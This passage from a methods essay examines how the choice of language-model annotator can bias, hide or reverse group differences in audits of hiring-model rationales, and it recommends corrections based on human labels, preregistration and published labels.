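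Several annotator models can't replace the human sample either, because their errors are correlated. Ludwig and colleagues point out that auditors therefore can't use one model's labels to correct another's, as they could if the errors were independent. If all the annotators in an audit raise more false alarms for women, their agreement makes the false gap look better supported.

An auditor who thinks a category such as "cites personality" has no true answer might define it as whatever a certain model labels that way. The comparison would then be correct by definition, but it would describe only how that model responds to the rationales, which a rejected applicant or a regulator has no reason to care about.

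Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and estimated how topics related to facts about each bill's sponsor. The uncorrected results were often substantially biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased for every combination of model and prompt. The corrected results were also more precise than those from the 250 human labels alone. Using 125 human labels gave similar results. The relationships in an audit may be weaker than those between party and policy, so neither number of labels is a safe minimum.

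The correction also limits the damage an auditor can do by trying different annotators until one gives the desired result. Each model and prompt may lead to a different answer without the correction, but the corrected results all estimate the same gap, the one the human coders would have found by reading everything.

### Faults in the reference labels

Every correction that relies on human labels is affected by errors in those labels. Karjus notes that such corrections work only relative to the reference annotations. Suppose the human coders in the example also see personality more readily in women and make the same false alarms as the annotator. The difference between the two sets of labels is then zero in both groups, so the correction changes nothing. The auditor would again report the false gap of four points, now with the apparent backing of a human check.

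In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated texts labelled by two imperfect coders, with a true relationship of 1.0 between the label and another variable. Design-based supervised learning using the coders' majority label badly underestimated this relationship in all three scenarios, and none of its 95% intervals contained the true value in 1,000 runs of each scenario. Majority voting didn't help because both coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts.

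In the same simulations, the estimate of the label's overall rate stayed within one percentage point of the truth because false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out, but these errors still distorted the relationship. An auditor who checked only that people and the annotator agreed on the overall rate could therefore still get the comparison between groups wrong.

Chew and Williams propose adding an expert who reviews a random subset of the human-labelled sample and decides the correct labels. The method uses these decisions to correct for the coders' errors, then uses the corrected sample to correct for the annotator's. This made estimates more precise than using the expert's labels alone in the two easier scenarios, but barely improved precision in the hardest. The expert can concentrate on texts where the coders disagreed, but must also review some where they agreed, because both may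 have made the same error. If the expert makes that error too, the bias remains.

The obvious danger in a bias audit is that the expert and the coders may react to the group cue. If the candidate's sex isn't part of the argument, the auditor can randomly show each person either the original rationale or a version with the names and pronouns swapped. A coder who more readily reads personality into rationales about women will then make that mistake equally often on both groups' rationales. If sex is part of the argument, the swap changes the reason itself, so the auditor has to rely on coders who can defend their reading of the original.

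## How far the choice of annotator changes an audit's result

Two auditors can use the same decisions, rationales and codebook and still reach different conclusions because they used different annotator models. Changing the annotator can alter the size of a difference between groups, its statistical significance or its direction. Auditors may not be able to predict this from ordinary validation scores.

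Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 rationales about men and 200 of 1,000 about women cite personality. Three annotators each find 90% of these rationales in both groups and differ only in how their false alarms are split between men and women.

| Annotator | Specificity, men / women | Overall accuracy | Observed rate, men / women | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 / 0.90 | 92% | 22% / 26% | +4 points |
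| B | 0.925 / 0.925 | 92% | 24% / 24% | 0 |
| C | 0.90 / 0.95 | 92% | 26% / 22% | −4 points |

All three annotators would have the same accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in a validation report that pooled men and women. Yet A and C produce statistically significant gaps in opposite directions, and more data would only make the auditors who used them more confident in their contradictory findings.

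None of the studies described here tested the effect of annotator choice directly, which would mean having several annotators label the rationales from one bias audit with the same codebook and comparing the resulting gaps. Young's twelve audited models changed rank from one classifier to another, but the classifiers also used different criteria. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations of annotator models test a single model or configuration. The best evidence comes from studies that relabelled human-written text, so it shows what can happen in an audit of AI rationales but not how often.

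### Relabelling published studies

The largest of these studies, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), uses "LLM hacking" for any case in which a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. The name echoes *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, but it covers honest choices as well as deliberate manipulation.

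Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from published datasets of tweets, news articles, party manifestos and other texts. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, for example in texts by men than in texts by women. A bias audit makes the same kind of comparison. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

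| Annotator model | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.0% | 43.8% | 9.5% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

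The false-positive rate covers comparisons in which the human labels showed no significant difference. The next two columns cover comparisons in which the human labels did show one. The overall risk averages the two situations with equal weight, so 31% isn't the share of all tests that went wrong.

Larger annotators did better almost entirely because they missed or reversed fewer real differences. The false-positive rate was about 26% for both the smallest and the largest Llama models, when a sound test at the 5% level should give about 5%. Using a larger annotator therefore did very little to reduce an auditor's risk of falsely accusing a model.

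Baumann and colleagues calculated these rates by treating the results from the human labels as correct, which is a generous assumption. If a test on the human labels gives a p-value of 0.06 and the same test on a model's labels gives 0.04, the model's result counts as a false positive even though the two are nearly the same. Disagreements of this kind were common, and error rates approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05. But Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the models' task easier. They report that their estimates stayed largely stable in checks that allowed for uncertainty in the human-labelled results.

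The risk of error fell as the true difference grew, but some errors remained even far from the significance threshold. Estimates of the difference's size were poor throughout. When GPT-4o's labels led to a significant result in the right direction, the estimated difference was within 10% of the one from human labels only 2.7% of the time.

High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't eliminate it. In one task, some labels had an F1 score of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Strong agreement among the human annotators didn't predict a low risk, and passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee reliable conclusions.

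*Benchmark Illusion* isolates the effect of model choice more cleanly because it keeps the data and analysis fixed. It reanalyses a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. In the original analysis, trained people scored the pupils' argumentative essays against a rubric, and the effect size for social studies essays was 0.44. In the reanalysis, eight language models scored the same essays. Every model's scores showed a significant benefit, but the estimated effect sizes ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B.

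Checking the models' scores against human scores would not have shown which model's estimate was closest to the original. Gpt-oss-120B's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores, at 0.73, but gave a fairly modest effect. Gemma's estimate was the closest, though its scores had a correlation of 0.65. A model can rank essays much as people do and still mark the treated pupils' essays a little too harshly, which shrinks the effect.

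The same paper also relabelled reports from Russian state television. The original study had found that the broadcaster tended to credit Russian officials with good economic news and to attribute bad news to outside forces. Labels from some models reproduced this finding, but labels from others supported the opposite conclusion, that the reports were more likely to blame officials for bad news.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) also found that the choice of annotator can reverse the sign of a result. Their chapter in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, a book due out in 2027, reanalyses three political science datasets, keeping each regression the same and changing only the source of the labels. One regression tests whether the incivility of American politicians' tweets differs by party, chamber and gender, which is close in form to a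 bias audit. Another dataset served as a comparison because all the models had labelled it about equally well, so their account predicts similar results whichever model supplies the labels. A correction based on a sample of human labels restored valid estimates but widened the margins of error.

Annotators with similar scores can produce different measures because they make different errors. The best chat model on the incivility task, GPT-5.5-mini, mislabelled 16% of the civil tweets and 47% of the uncivil ones. Gemma 4 caught noticeably more of the uncivil tweets but mislabelled more of the civil ones. If one party's tweets contain more borderline sarcasm, the two models would label that party's tweets differently. For 46.1% of the tweets, at least one of six annotators gave the wrong label, so the choice of annotator affected far more labels than any single accuracy score would suggest.

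### Agreement of 0.16 to 0.69 across fourteen studies

*The signal is the ceiling* cites a 2025 working paper, *Data Annotation with Large Language Models*, for the finding that models labelling the texts of fourteen published studies agreed with one another only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.16 and 0.69. The working paper's lead author, Eddie Yang (2025), who also co-wrote *Benchmark Illusion*, summarised the findings in a series of posts that October, describing the agreement between models as "only moderate" and better for larger models.

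Anonymous reading notes on the working paper, headed *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, give the same range. They also report that 15 models relabelled texts from 14 political science studies, and that switching to a model's labels changed a study's conclusion 37% of the time. The models' agreement with the original labels was even lower, at 0.12 to 0.41. Some of those original labels came from older machine-learning classifiers, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people disagreed with the models.

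The range is a poor guide to how much an audit's result would change with the annotator. Neither account makes clear whether its ends are pairs of models or whole studies, and alpha can be low for a rare label even when raw agreement is high. More importantly, alpha measures agreement on individual texts. Frequent disagreements can leave a comparison between two groups unchanged if they fall evenly on both, and a few can change it if they fall on the texts that decide the result. The 37% is closer to what an auditor needs to know, although it too comes from human-written text.

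### The annotator compared with other design choices

Some evidence suggests that the choice of annotator matters more to an audit's result than the exact wording of the prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses from four AI models as safe or unsafe, using several wordings of the prompt and repeated runs. Messing then estimated how much the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt each contributed to the uncertainty in the average rating.

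| Source of variation | Share of the variance in the average rating |
|---|---|
| Which judge rated the responses | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Wording affecting some judges more than others | 12.4% |
| Wording affecting all judges alike | under 0.5% |

The first row overstates the danger for a comparison between groups. A judge that is simply stricter than another lowers the average rating for everyone, and much of that shift cancels out when an auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's. Disagreement about particular responses is more worrying, because those responses could be more common in one group. Messing didn't test whether they were.

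The low figure for wording is also only weak evidence about the effect of changing a codebook, because all the prompts had to keep the same task, rubric and answer format. Wording affected some judges more than others, so an auditor who tests paraphrases on one annotator can't assume the result holds for another. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that prompt style accounted for under 1% of the variation their statistical model explained. But that model explained only about 15% of the total variation in whether conclusions were right or wrong.

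Design choices made before any labelling can affect an audit's result as much as the bias it is meant to detect. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The applications differed only in names that suggested race and gender. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked applicants in groups of four.

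None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in ranking was 0.049 standard deviations. The gap between these two effects could be due to chance, so the position effect was at least comparable in size but not reliably larger.

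Question format made a much bigger difference when the researchers checked whether the models recognised disguised requests as fairness tests. Given a multiple-choice question, the models labelled 70% of the disguised requests as fairness tests, along with 74% of placebo requests that contained no demographic contrast. When the models answered in their own words, they identified 2% of the disguised requests as tests.

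Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error that could easily occur when comparing annotators. Rewording the instructions at first seemed to turn the results against Black applicants, with a contrast of −0.32. But the reworded requests had put Black and white names on different applications, and those with Black names happened to be weaker. Comparing the same applications reduced the contrast to −0.01. An auditor could make the same mistake if one annotator returns more unusable replies than another, because the gaps being compared would then be based on different rationales. Each comparison should therefore use only the rationales that every annotator labeled, and failures should be counted separately.

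### Newer models, large gaps and human teams

Many of these results come from models that are now well out of date. The newest annotators in Baumann and colleagues' study date from 2025, and stronger models could agree with one another more. Nakamura and colleagues, whose 13 models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found some support for this. Two randomly chosen models would disagree only about 8% of the time on texts that all three human coders labelled alike, but about 25% of the time on texts that divided the coders. Capable models may therefore be nearly interchangeable on clear rationales, and most of the risk may lie in less clear ones, such as Maria Jensen's "different perspective".

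A newer model is not always better for a given task. In *The signal is the ceiling*, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 under the same customised prompt slightly reduced accuracy.

Models may also agree more because they make the same mistakes. On the incivility task, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took each pair of chat-model configurations and divided the number of tweets both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average was 0.52, compared with about 0.13 if their errors were independent. On another task, the average was 0.63. As models converge, switching between them will change an audit's result less often, but the shared result could still be wrong.

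A change of annotator is much less likely to hide or reverse a large difference. The reading study showed a benefit with all eight models, though its size varied. An annotator's accuracy also limits how far it can move a result. With two groups of equal size, an annotator that is 95% accurate can distort the gap between them by at most ten percentage points. If labels from one such annotator show a gap of 30 points, the true gap must be at least 20, and labels from any other annotator with the same accuracy must show a gap of at least 10 in the same direction. This limit is of little help to most bias audits, because the gaps they look for are often smaller than ten points.

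The strongest reply to this evidence is that human coding teams differ too. In seven of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, the human coders agreed with one another fairly well, with an average alpha of 0.61. For all but the oldest model, agreement with the same coders ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven studies, the human coders' average alpha was only 0.28, and those models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The coders had no training or discussion beforehand, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Even so, these figures make it hard to treat a single human coder's labels as correct and the models' departures from them as errors.

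Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make a related criticism of earlier work, which compared several language models with a single pool of crowd workers and found the workers more stable. A fair comparison would use several pools of workers. Nobody knows whether the human results would look as stable if researchers hired three new assistants every month and repeated the task.

This reply rebuts the idea that human labels are naturally stable, but human annotators are still harder to replace than models. Recruiting a new team takes weeks and money, so few auditors could try twenty teams, whereas they can switch annotator models by changing a line of code. Baumann and colleagues accept that someone could manipulate results by recruiting particular people or altering their instructions, but consider this impractical on a large scale.

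### Picking an annotator after seeing the results

An auditor can report results selectively in good faith, through steps that each sound reasonable. For example, the first annotator's labels might show that a hiring model cites personality more often for men. The auditor finds this surprising, reads a few rationales, finds some real labelling mistakes and tries another annotator. The second annotator's labels show the expected result, with personality cited more often for women, and the auditor stops there without checking them as closely. An equally close check would probably have found just as many mistakes in the second set of labels.

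Someone who wants a particular result has much more room. Baumann and colleagues checked whether at least one of their combinations of model and prompt would give a chosen wrong answer:

| Wrong answer | All 18 models | Seven strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Report a difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| Hide a difference that the human labels show | 98.1% | 68.1% |

With all 18 models available, an auditor could also reverse a real difference 68.3% of the time. A company that wants its model to pass an audit would want to hide differences, while a critic might prefer to create them. Either could defend choosing a well-known, capable annotator.

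At least one combination also gave the correct verdict for 99.2% of the comparisons with no difference and 96.2% of those with a difference. The verdict therefore depended on the researcher's choice of combination in more than nine comparisons out of ten. These figures include some very small models and changes of prompt, so they overstate the effect of switching only between good annotators.

The more annotators an auditor tries, the more likely at least one is to give a false positive. If the true gap is zero and the auditor tries ten independent annotators, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real annotators aren't independent, which lowers that chance. The seven strongest models in the study had an average false-positive rate of about 27% and at least 35 combinations of model and prompt between them. If their errors had been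 independent, nearly every comparison would have produced at least one false positive. In fact, 69.7% did, because the combinations share errors and some comparisons are hard to get wrong.

A reader of the finished audit can't see the failed attempts, because the report names only one annotator and gives its accuracy. Baumann and colleagues describe legitimate and manipulated analyses as virtually impossible to tell apart afterwards.

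### Fixing the annotator and codebook in advance

The obvious remedy is to choose before seeing the comparison between groups, and to lodge the plan somewhere that records the date. For an audit of rationales, the plan should specify:

- the annotator's exact version and settings, with the full prompt and codebook
- the labels and groups to compare, and the statistical test
- the treatment of refusals and malformed replies
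- any other annotators the auditor will run, and what the audit will conclude if they disagree

An auditor can still test several candidates first, as long as the test uses human-labelled rationales and the auditor doesn't look at the group gaps each candidate would produce in the full audit. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, choosing the most accurate candidate lowered the overall risk by only about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. The auditor also needs to compare each candidate's error rates for men and women, as the example of annotators A, B and C shows.

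Plans sometimes have to change, for instance because a provider withdraws a model or the codebook has a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran show a workable way to handle such changes. They fixed their main test before collecting data, then added five further analyses and reported them separately from the 36 planned comparisons.

They also planted differences of known size in some of the rankings to test whether their method would recover them. The method measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish planted differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. An auditor could test labels similarly by adding a remark about temperament to a known number of rationales and checking whether each annotator's labels show the right increase for both groups.

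### Reporting several annotators

Fixing one annotator in advance prevents selection, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable choice would have given a different answer. To find out, the auditor has to run several annotators and report the gap under each, including any results that weaken the audit's conclusion. Messing's results suggest that the auditor doesn't need many. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error of the average safety rating by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination in the study would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only a further 5%.

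Different kinds of annotator are more informative than several similar ones. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera included RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they trained on human-labelled examples. All five chat-model configurations mislabelled the same 298 tweets in the incivility data, and RoBERTa labelled 182 of those correctly. A majority vote would still have got all 298 wrong, because the chat-model configurations outnumbered RoBERTa five to one. Reporting each annotator's labels separately, instead of only a combined label, keeps such disagreement visible.

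The spread between annotators shows how much a finding depends on which one the auditor chose. It isn't a margin of error, because even annotators that agree may all be wrong in the same direction. In the reading study, the eight models' estimates ran from 0.19 to 0.35, while the estimate from human scores was 0.44.

When annotator models disagree about the direction of a gap, a vote among them is a poor way to settle it. A correction based on a random sample of human labels is better, though somewhat less precise. Yang suggests that such corrections need 600 to 1,000 or more human labels to be worthwhile. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that combining the labels of several open-weight models recovered much of the lost precision.

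Baumann and colleagues are less positive about corrections, which in their tests reduced false positives but caused many more real differences to be missed. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Some of their datasets were so small that 1,000 labels covered much of the text, so model labels could add little. Machine labels should be more useful in an audit with tens of thousands of rationales, but for a small collection it might be best to have people read everything.

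For rationales with more than one defensible reading, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting bounds. The auditor calculates each group's rate twice, first counting every ambiguous rationale as negative and then counting every one as positive. Suppose that of 1,000 rationales about men, 150 clearly cite personality and another 50 are ambiguous, and that of 1,000 about women, 180 clearly cite it and another 80 are ambiguous. The rate is then 15% to 20% for men and 18% to 26% for women. The gap could be anywhere from 2 points higher for men (18 − 20) to 11 points higher for women (26 − 15), so the auditor can't tell from these labels which group has the higher rate.

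To find the ambiguous texts without reading everything, the auditor can use disagreement between models as a guide and have people check a random sample. The basic method assumes that the labels on the remaining texts are correct, so it doesn't protect against mistakes the annotators share.

### Publishing prompts, versions and labels

Others can test how much an audit's result depends on its annotator only if they can rerun the labelling, which requires the rationales, the codebook, the complete prompt and the exact model version. A product name isn't enough to identify the version. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that providers switch some names, such as those ending in "latest", to a new version without notice. They prefer open-weight models, which anyone can save and run again after the provider has moved to a newer one.

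Even then, a rerun may not give identical labels. In one of Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's tasks, three runs of Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. Individual labels can change even when the scores are this steady, and a few changes in influential cases can shift a regression's estimates. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend repeating the labelling and reporting how much the final estimate varies, along with the scores.

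The auditor should publish every annotator's label for every rationale, linked to the case and the group. Readers can then recalculate the gap under each annotator, find the rationales that account for any difference between annotators, and decide whether the wording supports the label, even after a model is no longer available. The release should include labels from annotators that the auditor tried and rejected, with the reason for each rejection, because an auditor reporting selectively would leave those labels out.
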